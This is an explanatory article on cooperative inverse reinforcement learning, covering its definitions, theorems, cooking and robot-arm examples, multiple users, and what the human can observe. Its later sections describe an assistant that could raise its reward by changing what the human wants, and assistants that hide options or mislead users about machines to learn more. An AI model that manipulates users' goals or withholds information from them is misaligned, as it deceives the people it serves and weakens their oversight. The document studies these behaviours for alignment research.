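# Assumptions and scalability limits of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

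## The game and what its theorems promise

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an assistant that tries to help a person without knowing at first what she wants. The two act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows which outcomes earn it, so the assistant has to infer this from her actions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Many later papers call it the assistance game.

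In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer writes a reward function (a rule that scores situations and actions) and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total reward. The model addresses a familiar problem with this approach, which is that a designer who writes the wrong function gets the wrong behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take an example from a standard textbook, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

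Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, so nobody has to write it by hand. This leaves two problems. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee every morning could end up trying to get coffee for itself. Second, IRL assumes the person is an expert who does her task as efficiently as she can, as if nobody were learning from her, which rules out teaching. If she just brews a quick cup, for example, she doesn't show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee. Cooperative IRL (CIRL) solves the first problem by making the human's reward the robot's fixed objective, whatever that reward turns out to be. It solves the second by treating the human as a player who can choose her actions partly for what they reveal.

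### The definition

A CIRL game has these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant (the R stands for robot);
- T, the transition distribution, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
- Θ, the goal space, whose members θ are the possible goals;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players earn from a state and a pair of actions when the goal is θ;
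- P₀, the shared prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and the goal;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. They then earn the reward, see each other's action, and move to a new state drawn from T. The assistant's choices may depend only on the states and actions so far, so it cannot use the reward it earns to infer the goal.

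A referee for NIPS (2016), which accepted the paper and put its reviews online, found it strange that a human who has a goal should also know a probability distribution over it, and suggested reading P₀ as the assistant's initial belief. That reading is sensible, but the human must still know this belief to foresee how the assistant will interpret her. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) explain in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that because both players know P₀, either can compute the assistant's belief at any point, given the human's policy.

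The order of play differs between papers. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, let the human see the assistant's action before she commits to hers, reasoning that people can usually predict a robot's movement from its beginning. Lazarski and Fisac have the human move first and the assistant respond within the same step, so the assistant can immediately use what it has just learned. If both moved simultaneously, it would have to wait until the next step. This difference matters when comparing results across papers.

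### Policies, beliefs and planning problems

A policy is a rule that picks a player's action based on what that player has seen. In a CIRL game, the value of a policy pair, one policy for each player, is its discounted total reward, averaged over P₀. An optimal pair has the highest value. A best response only has to yield the highest value given one particular policy of the other player, which is a weaker condition.

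The assistant's belief is its current probability distribution over goals. It starts from the prior and changes by Bayes' rule after each human action:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a human with goal θ would have taken this action.

The second factor depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. So the same action can carry a lot of information under one policy and none under another.

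The theory builds on two standard planning problems. The first is the partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts without seeing the full state. The agent receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a belief about the parts it can't see. A classic result holds that it can do as well by basing its actions on that belief as on the whole history. If the human follows a fixed rule that depends only on the state and her goal, the assistant faces a POMDP. The human becomes part of the environment, her goal is the hidden part of the state, and her actions are the observations.

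A human who adapts to the assistant can no longer be modelled as part of the environment. There are then two cooperating decision-makers with different information, which makes their joint problem a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP). Dec-POMDPs are much harder to solve than single-agent POMDPs. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains that each agent must in general keep track of what the others believe, including what they believe about its own beliefs. A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP in which the only private information is the value of θ, and most of the theory's results come from this restriction.

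### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with an office-supply factory. The goal θ is a number between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human acts once, then the assistant acts once on its own. The human can make two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The assistant can make 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips.

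If the human ignores the assistant and maximises her own immediate reward, she can make two staples, worth 2(1 − θ), one of each item, worth 1, or two paperclips, worth 2θ. She makes staples when θ is below 0.5 and paperclips when it is above. Making one of each is as good as the other options only when θ is exactly 0.5. IRL assumes this kind of expert demonstration.

According to a theorem in the same paper, an assistant that acts alone and can learn nothing further does best to act as though θ equalled the mean of its belief. If it sees two staples, it infers that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with mean 0.25, so 90 staples are worth 67.5 on average, against 50 for the mixed batch. By the same reasoning, it should respond to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and should make the mixed batch, which earns 50, against 45 for a batch of one kind.

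A human who foresees these responses is really choosing between three totals for the team:

| Human makes | Assistant makes | Team total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each does at least as well as making only staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92. It does at least as well as making only paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, or θ ≤ 51/92. So she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554. At θ = 0.49, this lowers her immediate reward from 1.02 to 1 but raises the team's total from 46.92 to 51.

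The assistant has no reason to change its responses once she plays this way. Two staples now imply a mean θ of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still its best response. One of each implies a mean of 0.5, so the mixed batch is still best in that case. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify the pair as the optimal equilibrium of the example.

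The better pair increases the expected total by only about 0.4 per cent. With the expert human, the team earns 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which averages exactly 69 under the uniform prior. The better pair improves on that only when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The improvement rises from zero at the edges of this range to 5 in the middle, so its average under the prior is the area of a triangle of width 10/92 and height 5, which is 25/92, or about 0.27. This brings the expected total to about 69.27. Even an assistant that knew θ from the start would bring it only to about 69.28. The example proves that expert demonstration can be the wrong policy, but it does not show how much this matters elsewhere.

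Another referee, in the NIPS reports, asked whether the result depends on the two players' different abilities. It does in this example. If the human had the assistant's three options, then as a lone expert she would make 50 of each for θ between 4/9 and 5/9. The team does best with a mixed batch from both players for exactly the same values of θ, so it would lose no reward if she acted as an expert demonstrator.

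The effect can also occur when the human and robot have the same abilities. In a simulated navigation task from the 2016 paper, the human steers the robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then starts from a random position and acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of features of each location, with θ as the weights. An expert drives straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. A human who is trying to teach the robot also visits the other area of high reward. The researchers compared the two policies on 500 random goals and measured regret, the reward the robot loses by not knowing θ. Hadfield-Menell reports in his thesis that teaching reduced regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten.

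These differences are large, but they come from simulated humans and a robot that always ran a standard IRL algorithm. The teaching policy only approximated the best response to that algorithm. The experiment therefore supports the claim that expert demonstration earns less reward than the pair could achieve, but it does not measure how much an optimal pair would earn. A referee also wondered whether the gap arose because the expert had only one trajectory in which to show her preferences.

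### The cooking game

Much of the later work uses a kitchen instead. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) makes each possible goal a recipe, defined by the quantity of each ingredient. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat. Tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The state records how much of each ingredient the players have prepared. At every step, the human and the assistant each prepare one unit of any ingredient, or nothing. Both earn 1 if they complete the recipe the human wants and 0 otherwise. The assistant initially assigns equal probability to every recipe, and the human cannot tell it which one she wants. This restriction represents the difficulty people have in stating what they want. Adding recipes enlarges the goal space, and adding ingredients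 enlarges both players' action sets.

In the two-recipe game, expert behaviour is suboptimal even though the two players have identical abilities. The assistant opens with meat, which both meals need. A human who acts as if alone picks at random among the ingredients her meal needs: bread or meat for a sandwich, and bread, meat or tomatoes for soup. If she opens with bread, the assistant's belief that she wants a sandwich rises only from 50 to 60 per cent, and it may still make the wrong meal. In the optimal pair of strategies, she opens with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing in the first round if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would be pointless if she were cooking alone, but here it tells the assistant that she wants the sandwich, because she would have made tomatoes for soup. They still have time to finish, since two players have four moves in two rounds and the sandwich needs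 only three.

Fisac and colleagues use an earlier variant called ChefWorld, in which the ingredients pass through stages of preparation. Spinach can be absent or chopped; tomatoes can be absent, chopped or puréed; and bread can be absent, sliced or toasted. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the assistant can purée or toast. Success rates from the two versions are not directly comparable, and Hadfield-Menell's thesis confusingly uses the name ChefWorld for the version with quantities.

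### What the theorems establish

The central result of the 2016 paper, Theorem 1, is that every CIRL game has an equivalent POMDP with a single decision-maker, an imagined coordinator who instructs both players. The POMDP's hidden state combines the world state and the goal, so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that achieves the same total reward.

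A corollary is that in at least one optimal pair of policies, the assistant's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's depends only on these and θ itself, which she alone knows. Neither player needs to remember the history that produced the belief.

The assistant's belief is easy to leave out of this statement. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and the goal, and models the human that way for simplicity. The corollary is weaker because it lets the human's policy depend on the assistant's belief as well. She can act differently towards an assistant that has already understood her than towards one that is about to make the wrong meal. A human model without the belief cannot represent that difference.

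In some games, expert behaviour is not the human's best response to an assistant that plays its own best response to an expert human (Theorem 3). The office-supplies example proves this, and the variant with equal abilities shows that expert demonstration can be optimal in other games.

None of these results shows that a real person and a real assistant will end up playing an optimal pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish computing an optimal pair from "solving" the game, and describe the pair as the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns her goal. The reduction to a POMDP assumes that somebody can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality" when one player is a person. They leave to future work how two independent actors would arrive at policies that suit each other.

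The difficulty remains even if both players are perfectly rational, because a game can have several optimal policy pairs. Fisac and colleagues give an example in which a human presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The button can stand for the object of the same colour or of the other colour, and either code works if both players use it. If the human uses one code and the assistant uses the other, the human gets the wrong object every time.

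Two players can also settle on a pair of policies that is worse than another available pair. Hadfield-Menell proves this in his thesis with a game in which two equally likely goals differ only over whether lava is good or bad, and the human must teach in a place where lava makes no difference. Several demonstrations there are equally good. If she chooses among them at random, the assistant learns nothing about lava, and neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. If they had agreed that one demonstration means "good" and another means "bad", the assistant would always choose correctly.

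A technical note on the forum LessWrong, *general cooperative inverse rl convergence*, gives conditions under which play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain more than a little by changing only their own. The note calls these conditions "arguably very strong". Even when they hold, the equilibrium need not be an optimal pair, as the lava game shows.

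### The conditions behind the results

A claim that some assistant has the guarantees of CIRL is a claim that the following conditions hold, at least approximately.

| Condition | Where the theory uses it |
|---|---|
| One human, whose goal stays fixed | Theorem 1 needs only \|S\| × \|Θ\| hidden states because θ is the only private fact and never changes. Several people with separate goals, or a goal that shifts during play, would add more hidden information. |
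| A shared prior that includes the true goal | The value of a pair is an average over P₀, and the corollary relies on both players computing the same belief. Bayes' rule can never raise a goal from probability zero. |
| Full observation of the state and of both players' actions | Theorem 1 and its corollary. If either player saw something the other did not, θ would no longer be the only private fact, and the harder Dec-POMDP would return. |
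| Policies agreed in advance | The optimality of the pair. The coordinator in Theorem 1 instructs both players, and nothing in the proof explains how they would reach the same agreement without one. |
| An optimal human | The assistant's half of the pair. As Malik and colleagues point out, the policy that comes out of the reduction is optimal only if the human always picks her optimal action; other models of the human lead to other policies. |
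| Known dynamics | Computing the pair. T is part of the game's definition, and planning in the equivalent POMDP uses it to predict what each action will do. |
| Small, finite sets of states, actions and goals | Computation, not the definition itself. Fisac and colleagues note that the formulation extends to infinite sets and restrict themselves to finite ones for tractability. Laidlaw and colleagues count around ten goals or fewer in the small-scale studies that preceded theirs. |

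## Choosing the possible goals and the shared prior

The designer of an assistance game first has to specify the goal space Θ and the prior P₀. The prior limits what the assistant can learn, because a goal that starts at probability zero stays there. It also lets the human predict what the assistant will conclude from her actions.

Until the human acts, the assistant can rely only on the prior, so even a prior that looks neutral affects its choice. In the office-supplies example, the prior's mean is 0.5, so an assistant that had to act first would make the mixed batch, worth 50. If its actual users' goals averaged 0.2, making 90 staples would be worth 72 to them on average.

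### A goal the assistant cannot represent

Suppose the assistant considers only two goals and thinks them equally likely, but the human has neither. Each action she takes is twice as likely under the first goal as under the second. After ten actions the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1 in favour of the first, and the assistant is 99.9 per cent sure of a goal she does not have. More evidence of the same kind makes it surer, which weakens its reason to let her switch it off.

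The assistant does not detect how badly both goals fit the human's actions, because Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the actions' probabilities under the two goals. Suppose the human has four possible actions, and the one she takes each time has probability 0.1 under the favoured goal and 0.05 under the other. Someone choosing at random would take it with probability 0.25. Her ten actions are therefore 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, times more likely under random choice than under the goal the assistant now considers almost certain.

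Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose a way to keep it. They start from a common model of behaviour, the Boltzmann-rational human, who picks actions with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the cheapest action. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues make the robot infer it along with the goal:

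new belief in (θ, β) ∝ old belief in (θ, β) × probability of the human's action given θ and β.

If some goal explains her behaviour well, the belief concentrates on that goal and a high β. If none does, the most likely β is low for every goal, meaning that her actions look almost random whichever goal the robot assumes. The robot can flag this case.

To test the method, twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's possible goals were 19 different weightings of three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, which none of the features measures, the robot's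 belief was concentrated on the lowest values of β and spread roughly evenly over all the goals.

Two other tasks exposed weaknesses. From a different starting position, some routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from them with high confidence that the laptop mattered. A missing goal can therefore go undetected if the goal space contains a similar one. The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. Most lowered it gradually, but the designers' formula rewards lowering it to table height immediately. Although the goal was in the space, the robot was uncertain of it after a single demonstration, but all twelve together were enough to identify it.

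In another version of the method, people push the arm while it is moving and the robot has to respond almost immediately. Here it estimates β from wasted effort:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who presses the cup straight down towards the table wastes little effort, so β̂ is high. Someone who turns a tilted cup upright may bring it slightly closer to the table, but a much smaller push would have lowered it as much, so β̂ is low. The robot then scales its update of θ by the probability that the known features explain the push.

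Twelve new participants tried both this method and one with a fixed β. When they corrected a feature the robot knew about, the two methods did equally well. When they corrected one it did not know about, estimating β led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. They did not report a significant difference in whether the robot did the task as they wanted. This is unsurprising, because estimating β can keep the robot from learning the wrong lesson but does not add the feature it lacks.

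All of these experiments use only a few features. Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation of their approach is that a rich goal space nearly always contains a goal that explains a given input, so exposing a gap in that space takes many varied observations. They also note that the method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of the human.

That last weakness is a particular problem for CIRL, because their model leaves out any thought the human gives to how the robot will respond. Under that model, the cook who waits to signal that she wants a sandwich seems to be wasting time. A detector in an assistance game would have to compare her behavior with a model of a human who teaches. Otherwise, it would wrongly flag her teaching as a sign that her goal was missing from the set of possible goals.

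### A prior the human does not know

Even with a complete goal space, the game can go wrong if the human misjudges the assistant's prior. Suppose there are two goals, A and B, and she wants A. She thinks the assistant gives A a probability of 0.5, but it actually gives it 0.1. She then takes an action that is three times as likely under A as under B. She expects this to raise the assistant's odds on A from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75, but they actually rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 0.25. She stops teaching because she thinks she has made her goal clear, while the assistant keeps working towards B. It would have taken three such actions to raise the assistant's probability for A to 0.75.

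This error is less serious than a missing goal, because enough evidence can overcome it. After five such actions, she would expect the assistant's probability to be 0.996, and it would actually be 0.96. But a human who believes that one action was enough has no reason to take four more, and in a short game like the cooking example there may be no time for them. If she instead underestimates the assistant's probability, she only wastes some actions on providing evidence it doesn't need.

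The two players can also disagree about which goals are possible. In the cooking game, doing nothing means "sandwich" only because both players know that soup is the one other option. If the assistant also considered a third recipe that a human would signal by doing nothing, it would not know whether the human wanted that recipe or a sandwich, and she would not realise that it was unsure.

Economists and game theorists have long debated this condition, which they call the common prior assumption. It holds that all agents' beliefs come from updating the same prior. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that if two agents share a prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows hers, and so on), those probabilities must be equal.

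Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists readily accept that people have their own utility functions but not their own probabilities, when standard expected utility theory derives both separately for each person. CIRL likewise makes the goal private and the prior common. The question remains open. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, defends the common prior as a requirement of rationality, whereas *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* studies models without it and denies that "anything can happen" in them.

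An assistant's designer can set aside much of this debate, because one of the two players is a machine whose prior they chose. The human still has to know that prior, because the assistant assumes she does and will misread her actions if she chose them with a different prior in mind. One remedy is for the assistant to display its belief. In the example above, the human would then see 0.25 instead of the 0.75 she expected, and she would keep teaching.

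Without a common prior, agreement takes communication. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, lists CIRL among the frameworks that assume a common prior and proves bounds for agents that lack one. In this model, N agents exchange messages until their expectations for each of M objectives differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The starting disagreement ν is the smallest total change in beliefs that would give the agents a common prior. For the human's assumed prior of (0.5, 0.5) and the assistant's actual prior of (0.1, 0.9), ν would be 0.8. Fully rational agents with unlimited computing power can reach agreement after

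O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages,

where D is the number of possible states in the largest task. The first term is the cost of establishing a common prior, which agents who already share one do not have to pay. Nayebi also proves a lower bound of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits in the worst case. It covers protocols in which the agents establish a common prior first and no single bit shifts the likelihoods by more than a fixed factor.

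If each goal counts as a state, these bounds imply that a larger goal space can make a common prior harder to establish. D grows quickly, since recipes with ten ingredients, each in a quantity from 0 to 3, already give 4¹⁰, or about a million, goals. But the bounds don't predict how hard the problem would be for a household robot. The lower bound shows only that some cases are hard, and an assistant may be able to choose the right action long before it and the human agree on every expectation. A common prior would not make agreement quick in general either. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi gives an upper bound on the time needed that grows exponentially as ε and δ shrink, even when the prior is shared.

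### A goal that changes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define Θ as a set of static parameters, so an assistant built on their definition treats all of the human's past actions as evidence about what she wants now. Suppose ten actions have each favoured goal A by 2 to 1, and the human then changes her mind and acts in ways that favour B by 2 to 1. The assistant needs ten more actions just to return to even odds, and this delay grows with the number of actions it observed before the change.

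A designer can shorten this delay by letting the goal change in the model. If the model includes a 5 per cent chance before each action that the human has switched between A and B, the odds after ten actions in favour of A are about 19 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. After she changes her mind, it takes only three actions for B to become the more likely goal. But the assistant can never be much more than 95 per cent sure of the goal, however consistently she behaves. The model is also no longer the game for which Theorem 1 was proved. It is a smaller departure from that game if the human gets a new goal only at the start of each round, because the goal then stays fixed throughout the round.

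This works only if the assistant's behaviour doesn't influence how the goal changes. If it does, the designer has to decide whether to reward the assistant according to the human's original goal or her final one. Suppose she wants a dish the assistant completes half the time, but the assistant could get her to want one it always completes. If her final goal counts, the assistant can raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 1 by changing what she wants. If her original goal counts, it may keep cooking something she no longer wants. The CIRL definition does not settle which goal should count, because it treats θ as fixed. Bobu and colleagues also leave the case of people changing their minds to future work.

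### Goals that belong to several people

With several people, the goal space has to cover combinations of goals. If each of three people could want any of ten recipes, there are 1,000 combinations. The designer also has to choose how to weigh one person's reward against another's, and people may no longer want to reveal their goals honestly.

Two people share a heating system that learns from how each of them sets it and then uses the average. One wants 20 degrees and the other wants 24. If both set it honestly, they get 22. If the first person sets it to 16 while the other still sets it to 24, the average is 20, which is what she wants. In the two-player game, she would have no reason to do this because she and the assistant have the same reward.

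Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues study this situation in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). Their robot maximises an aggregate of everyone's rewards, such as the sum or the minimum, while each human maximises only her own. They apply a voting theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to deterministic rules that turn demonstrations into robot behaviour, assuming that people care little about the demonstrations themselves compared with what the robot does afterwards. Under such a rule, each person can have a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if the rule limits the robot to two possible behaviours or lets one person decide.

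They also looked for manipulation in a small grid world, where the robot pools demonstrations from two people and runs a standard IRL algorithm on them. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two had similar preferences, but when their preferences conflicted, an approximate solver found a misleading demonstration that served her better than an honest one.

Even honest people may not give the robot the information it needs. Fickinger and colleagues consider a game in which people choose repeatedly from a set of options and the robot sees their choices but not how much they value each option. With one perfectly rational human, a robot that watches first and then commits to an option has zero regret. With several, regret can grow in proportion to the length of the game. For example, suppose two people value option A at 0.51 and option B at 0.49, while a third values B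 at 1 and A at 0. The robot sees two votes for A and one for B. If it picks A, the average reward is 0.34 per round, compared with 0.66 for B.

Honesty becomes easier to secure when a misleading demonstration costs something. The person who sets the heating to 16 degrees has to sit in the cold while she does it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if each person chooses for T rounds before the robot acts once, being honest less than a fraction γ of the time never pays, provided that

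T > R\* / ((1 − γ)Δ),

where R\* is the value of her favourite option and Δ is how much less she gets from the next best. With R\* = 0.6, Δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, this takes more than 30 rounds. The reason is simple, since lying gains her at most R\* and costs her at least Δ each time.

But an assistant that acts only once after 30 rounds of human work is not much help. If it acted 1,000 times on what it had learned, a lie could gain up to 1,000 times as much, and by the same argument, more than 30,000 rounds would be needed. The result shows that demonstrations can discourage deception when lying means giving up reward, but it does not give a practical way to run a shared assistant. Fickinger and colleagues describe the general problem as open.

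### Building the goal space and testing it

Designers can respond to a missing goal by widening the goal space. In the coffee experiment, adding a fourth feature for distance from the person would have been enough. But every added goal enlarges the planning problem, and a richer space makes the remaining gaps harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues suggest, as future work, that the robot use a small space by default and switch to a more expressive one when its confidence is low for every goal.

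Giving unlikely goals a small probability instead of zero also helps. Suppose the true goal starts with probability 0.001, and each action is twice as likely under it as under the only other goal. After ten actions the odds are 1,024 to 999 in favor of the true goal, so it is now slightly more probable than the other.

A designer can allow for goals that nobody has thought of by including a hypothesis that the human wants something else and modelling her behaviour under it as random. In the earlier example with four actions, suppose this hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and the two wrong goals split the rest equally. After five actions it is about twice as likely as the favoured wrong goal, and after ten it is about 190 times as likely. The assistant still can't plan for "something else", because the hypothesis includes no reward function. It can stop and ask, or ignore the input and continue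 with its original task, which are two of the responses that Bobu and colleagues suggest. Ignoring the input leaves the assistant acting on its prior, so this is reasonable only if that default behaviour is harmless.

The best way to find out whether these precautions work is to test them on goals deliberately left out of Θ. The designer can collect goals from the people who will use the assistant, remove some of them from Θ, and have people pursue those while the assistant tries to help. Where there are too many goals to list, as with houses in the video game Minecraft, the designer can use a random sample. The designer can then measure how often the assistant becomes confident of a wrong goal and how much reward is lost as a result. The left-out goals should include some that closely resemble goals still in Θ, because the laptop example suggests that these are the most likely to go undetected.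 Small tests provide only weak evidence, because an assistant that flags all of 20 randomly chosen left-out goals could still miss up to 14 per cent of such goals, at 95 per cent confidence.

The designer can also use the goals people report to check whether the prior gives each one a realistic probability. To test whether people know the assistant's prior, the designer can stop the game after each action, ask what they think the assistant now believes, and compare their answers with its actual belief.

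## Checking what the human and the assistant can observe

In a CIRL game, only the human knows her goal at the start, and both players observe everything else. Few real assistants work under these conditions. For example, a coding assistant reads logs that its user never opens, and a kitchen robot can't taste the soup that a cook can.

### Why private observations matter

The coordinator in Theorem 1 sees only what both players see and gives each player a rule for choosing an action based on that player's private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that in a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state must therefore include each player's history of observations. A CIRL game has no such histories to add.

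Suppose the human also reads a gauge that the assistant can't see, with two possible readings per step. After ten steps there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories of readings. With ten possible goals, her private information can take 10,240 values instead of ten, and the coordinator's rule has to cover them all. The problem grows similarly if the assistant has the private gauge, or if the human only learns what she wants along the way, for example by tasting the soup.

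Partial observability causes fewer problems when both players observe the same things. If neither can see inside the oven but both can read its thermometer, the goal is still the only private information, and the coordinator still needs only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. But the faster planning method of Malik and colleagues doesn't work without modification, because it derives the human's choice from the value of each of her actions in the true state, and she doesn't know which state that is.

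*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the size of the error with an example. An assistant tries to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips, and succeeds half the time. The human either runs an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or does nothing, which earns 0. A planner built on the assumption that she sees the state predicts that she will run the experiment only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5. But if the machine keeps no log, she can't tell whether the installation worked. Running the experiment then earns −0.5 on average, so her best choice is to do nothing.

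The assistant can raise the average reward from 0 to 0.5 by switching logging on before it installs the package. A planner that correctly models what the human sees will do this. With the wrong model, the planner already predicts 0.5 without logging, so it calculates no benefit from switching it on.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

Emmons and colleagues study a more general model, the partially observable assistance game. It adds a set of possible observations for each player, Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ (the A stands for assistant), and a distribution

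O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ),

which gives the probability of each pair of observations from the new state and both actions. Each player's policy depends on that player's own observations and actions so far, and the human's also depends on θ. Because the assistant's action appears in O, the assistant can influence what the human sees. In general, finding an optimal pair is as hard as solving a Dec-POMDP.

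An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and on immediate reward but give her a strictly more informative signal. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first, without knowing the state. For example, installing CUDA without a log interferes with her observations if the assistant could have done the same installation with one.

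If the human can learn everything the assistant knows from her own observations, at least one optimal pair involves no interfering actions. This may not hold when the assistant has private information. In another example, the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Only some of them work with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can remove versions from the list but can't send her a message. If four versions are available and one works, she has a one-in-four chance of picking it from the full list, but she is certain to pick it if the assistant removes the other three. Every optimal pair in this game involves interference, even though the human is perfectly rational.

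The shorter list doesn't necessarily give her less information. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work, she can learn from the shorter list which ones do, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares whole policies instead of single actions. They prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this second sense.

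They also show that a human who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game can form calibrated beliefs about the world even when the assistant interferes, meaning that her probabilities are right on average, so they avoid the word "deception". The result depends on that knowledge, though. A user who doesn't realize that the assistant has left versions off the list will pick the right one but may wrongly conclude that the others are unavailable.

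### Humans who are short-sighted or make mistakes

The assistant has a second reason to interfere when the human picks whatever is best for her right now, instead of playing her part of an optimal pair as she has so far. Suppose she must choose between two computers with ordinary processors (CPUs), one made by AMD and one by Intel. Later, the assistant must choose between a CPU machine and a graphics (GPU) machine for her. She cares a lot about whether she gets a CPU or a GPU and only a little about the manufacturer, but her first choice reveals only which manufacturer she prefers.

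The assistant can learn more by making one of the two machines look like a GPU machine. Suppose getting the right manufacturer now is worth 1 to the human, and getting the right type of machine later is worth 10. If the assistant shows her the truth, she gets the right manufacturer now, but the assistant has to guess the type later, for an average total of 6. If it misleads her, she gets the right manufacturer only half the time, but the assistant learns which type she wants, for an average total of 10.5.

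This example also has an optimal pair without interference, in which she picks the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", whatever she thinks of the two manufacturers. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand. They prove that in some games every optimal pair involves either interference or a human who gives up immediate reward to send a signal.

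The third reason is human error, which can apply even when neither player has private information. For example, a human has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the value of each setting, or a summary, which identifies only the better one. A perfectly rational human would earn 4 on average with either document.

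A Boltzmann-rational human makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0. At β = 1, she picks the better setting with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2 per cent, and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she picks correctly 73.1 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9 per cent of the time when it is 7. Her average is

½ × 0.731 × 1 + ½ × 0.999 × 7 ≈ 3.86.

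The assistant should therefore show her the summary, but this depends on β. At β = 0.5, the manual yields 3.71 and the summary only 3.52, because she now makes enough mistakes with the summary that knowing when the stakes are high helps her more. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β there is some game in which the assistant should interfere, which is a much weaker claim than that it should usually interfere.

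They suggest that people are more likely to misread the manual because it is more complicated, but the calculation does not include this effect. The manual does worse at β = 1 only because she sometimes learns from it that the choice hardly matters, and in the Boltzmann model she then chooses carelessly. A designer who wants to justify short summaries this way should first check that real users behave like the model.

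### What a communication channel changes

If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. In the CUDA example, the assistant could show the full list and say which versions work. Emmons and colleagues caution that their theorem ignores the time people need to read messages and the chance that they will misunderstand them.

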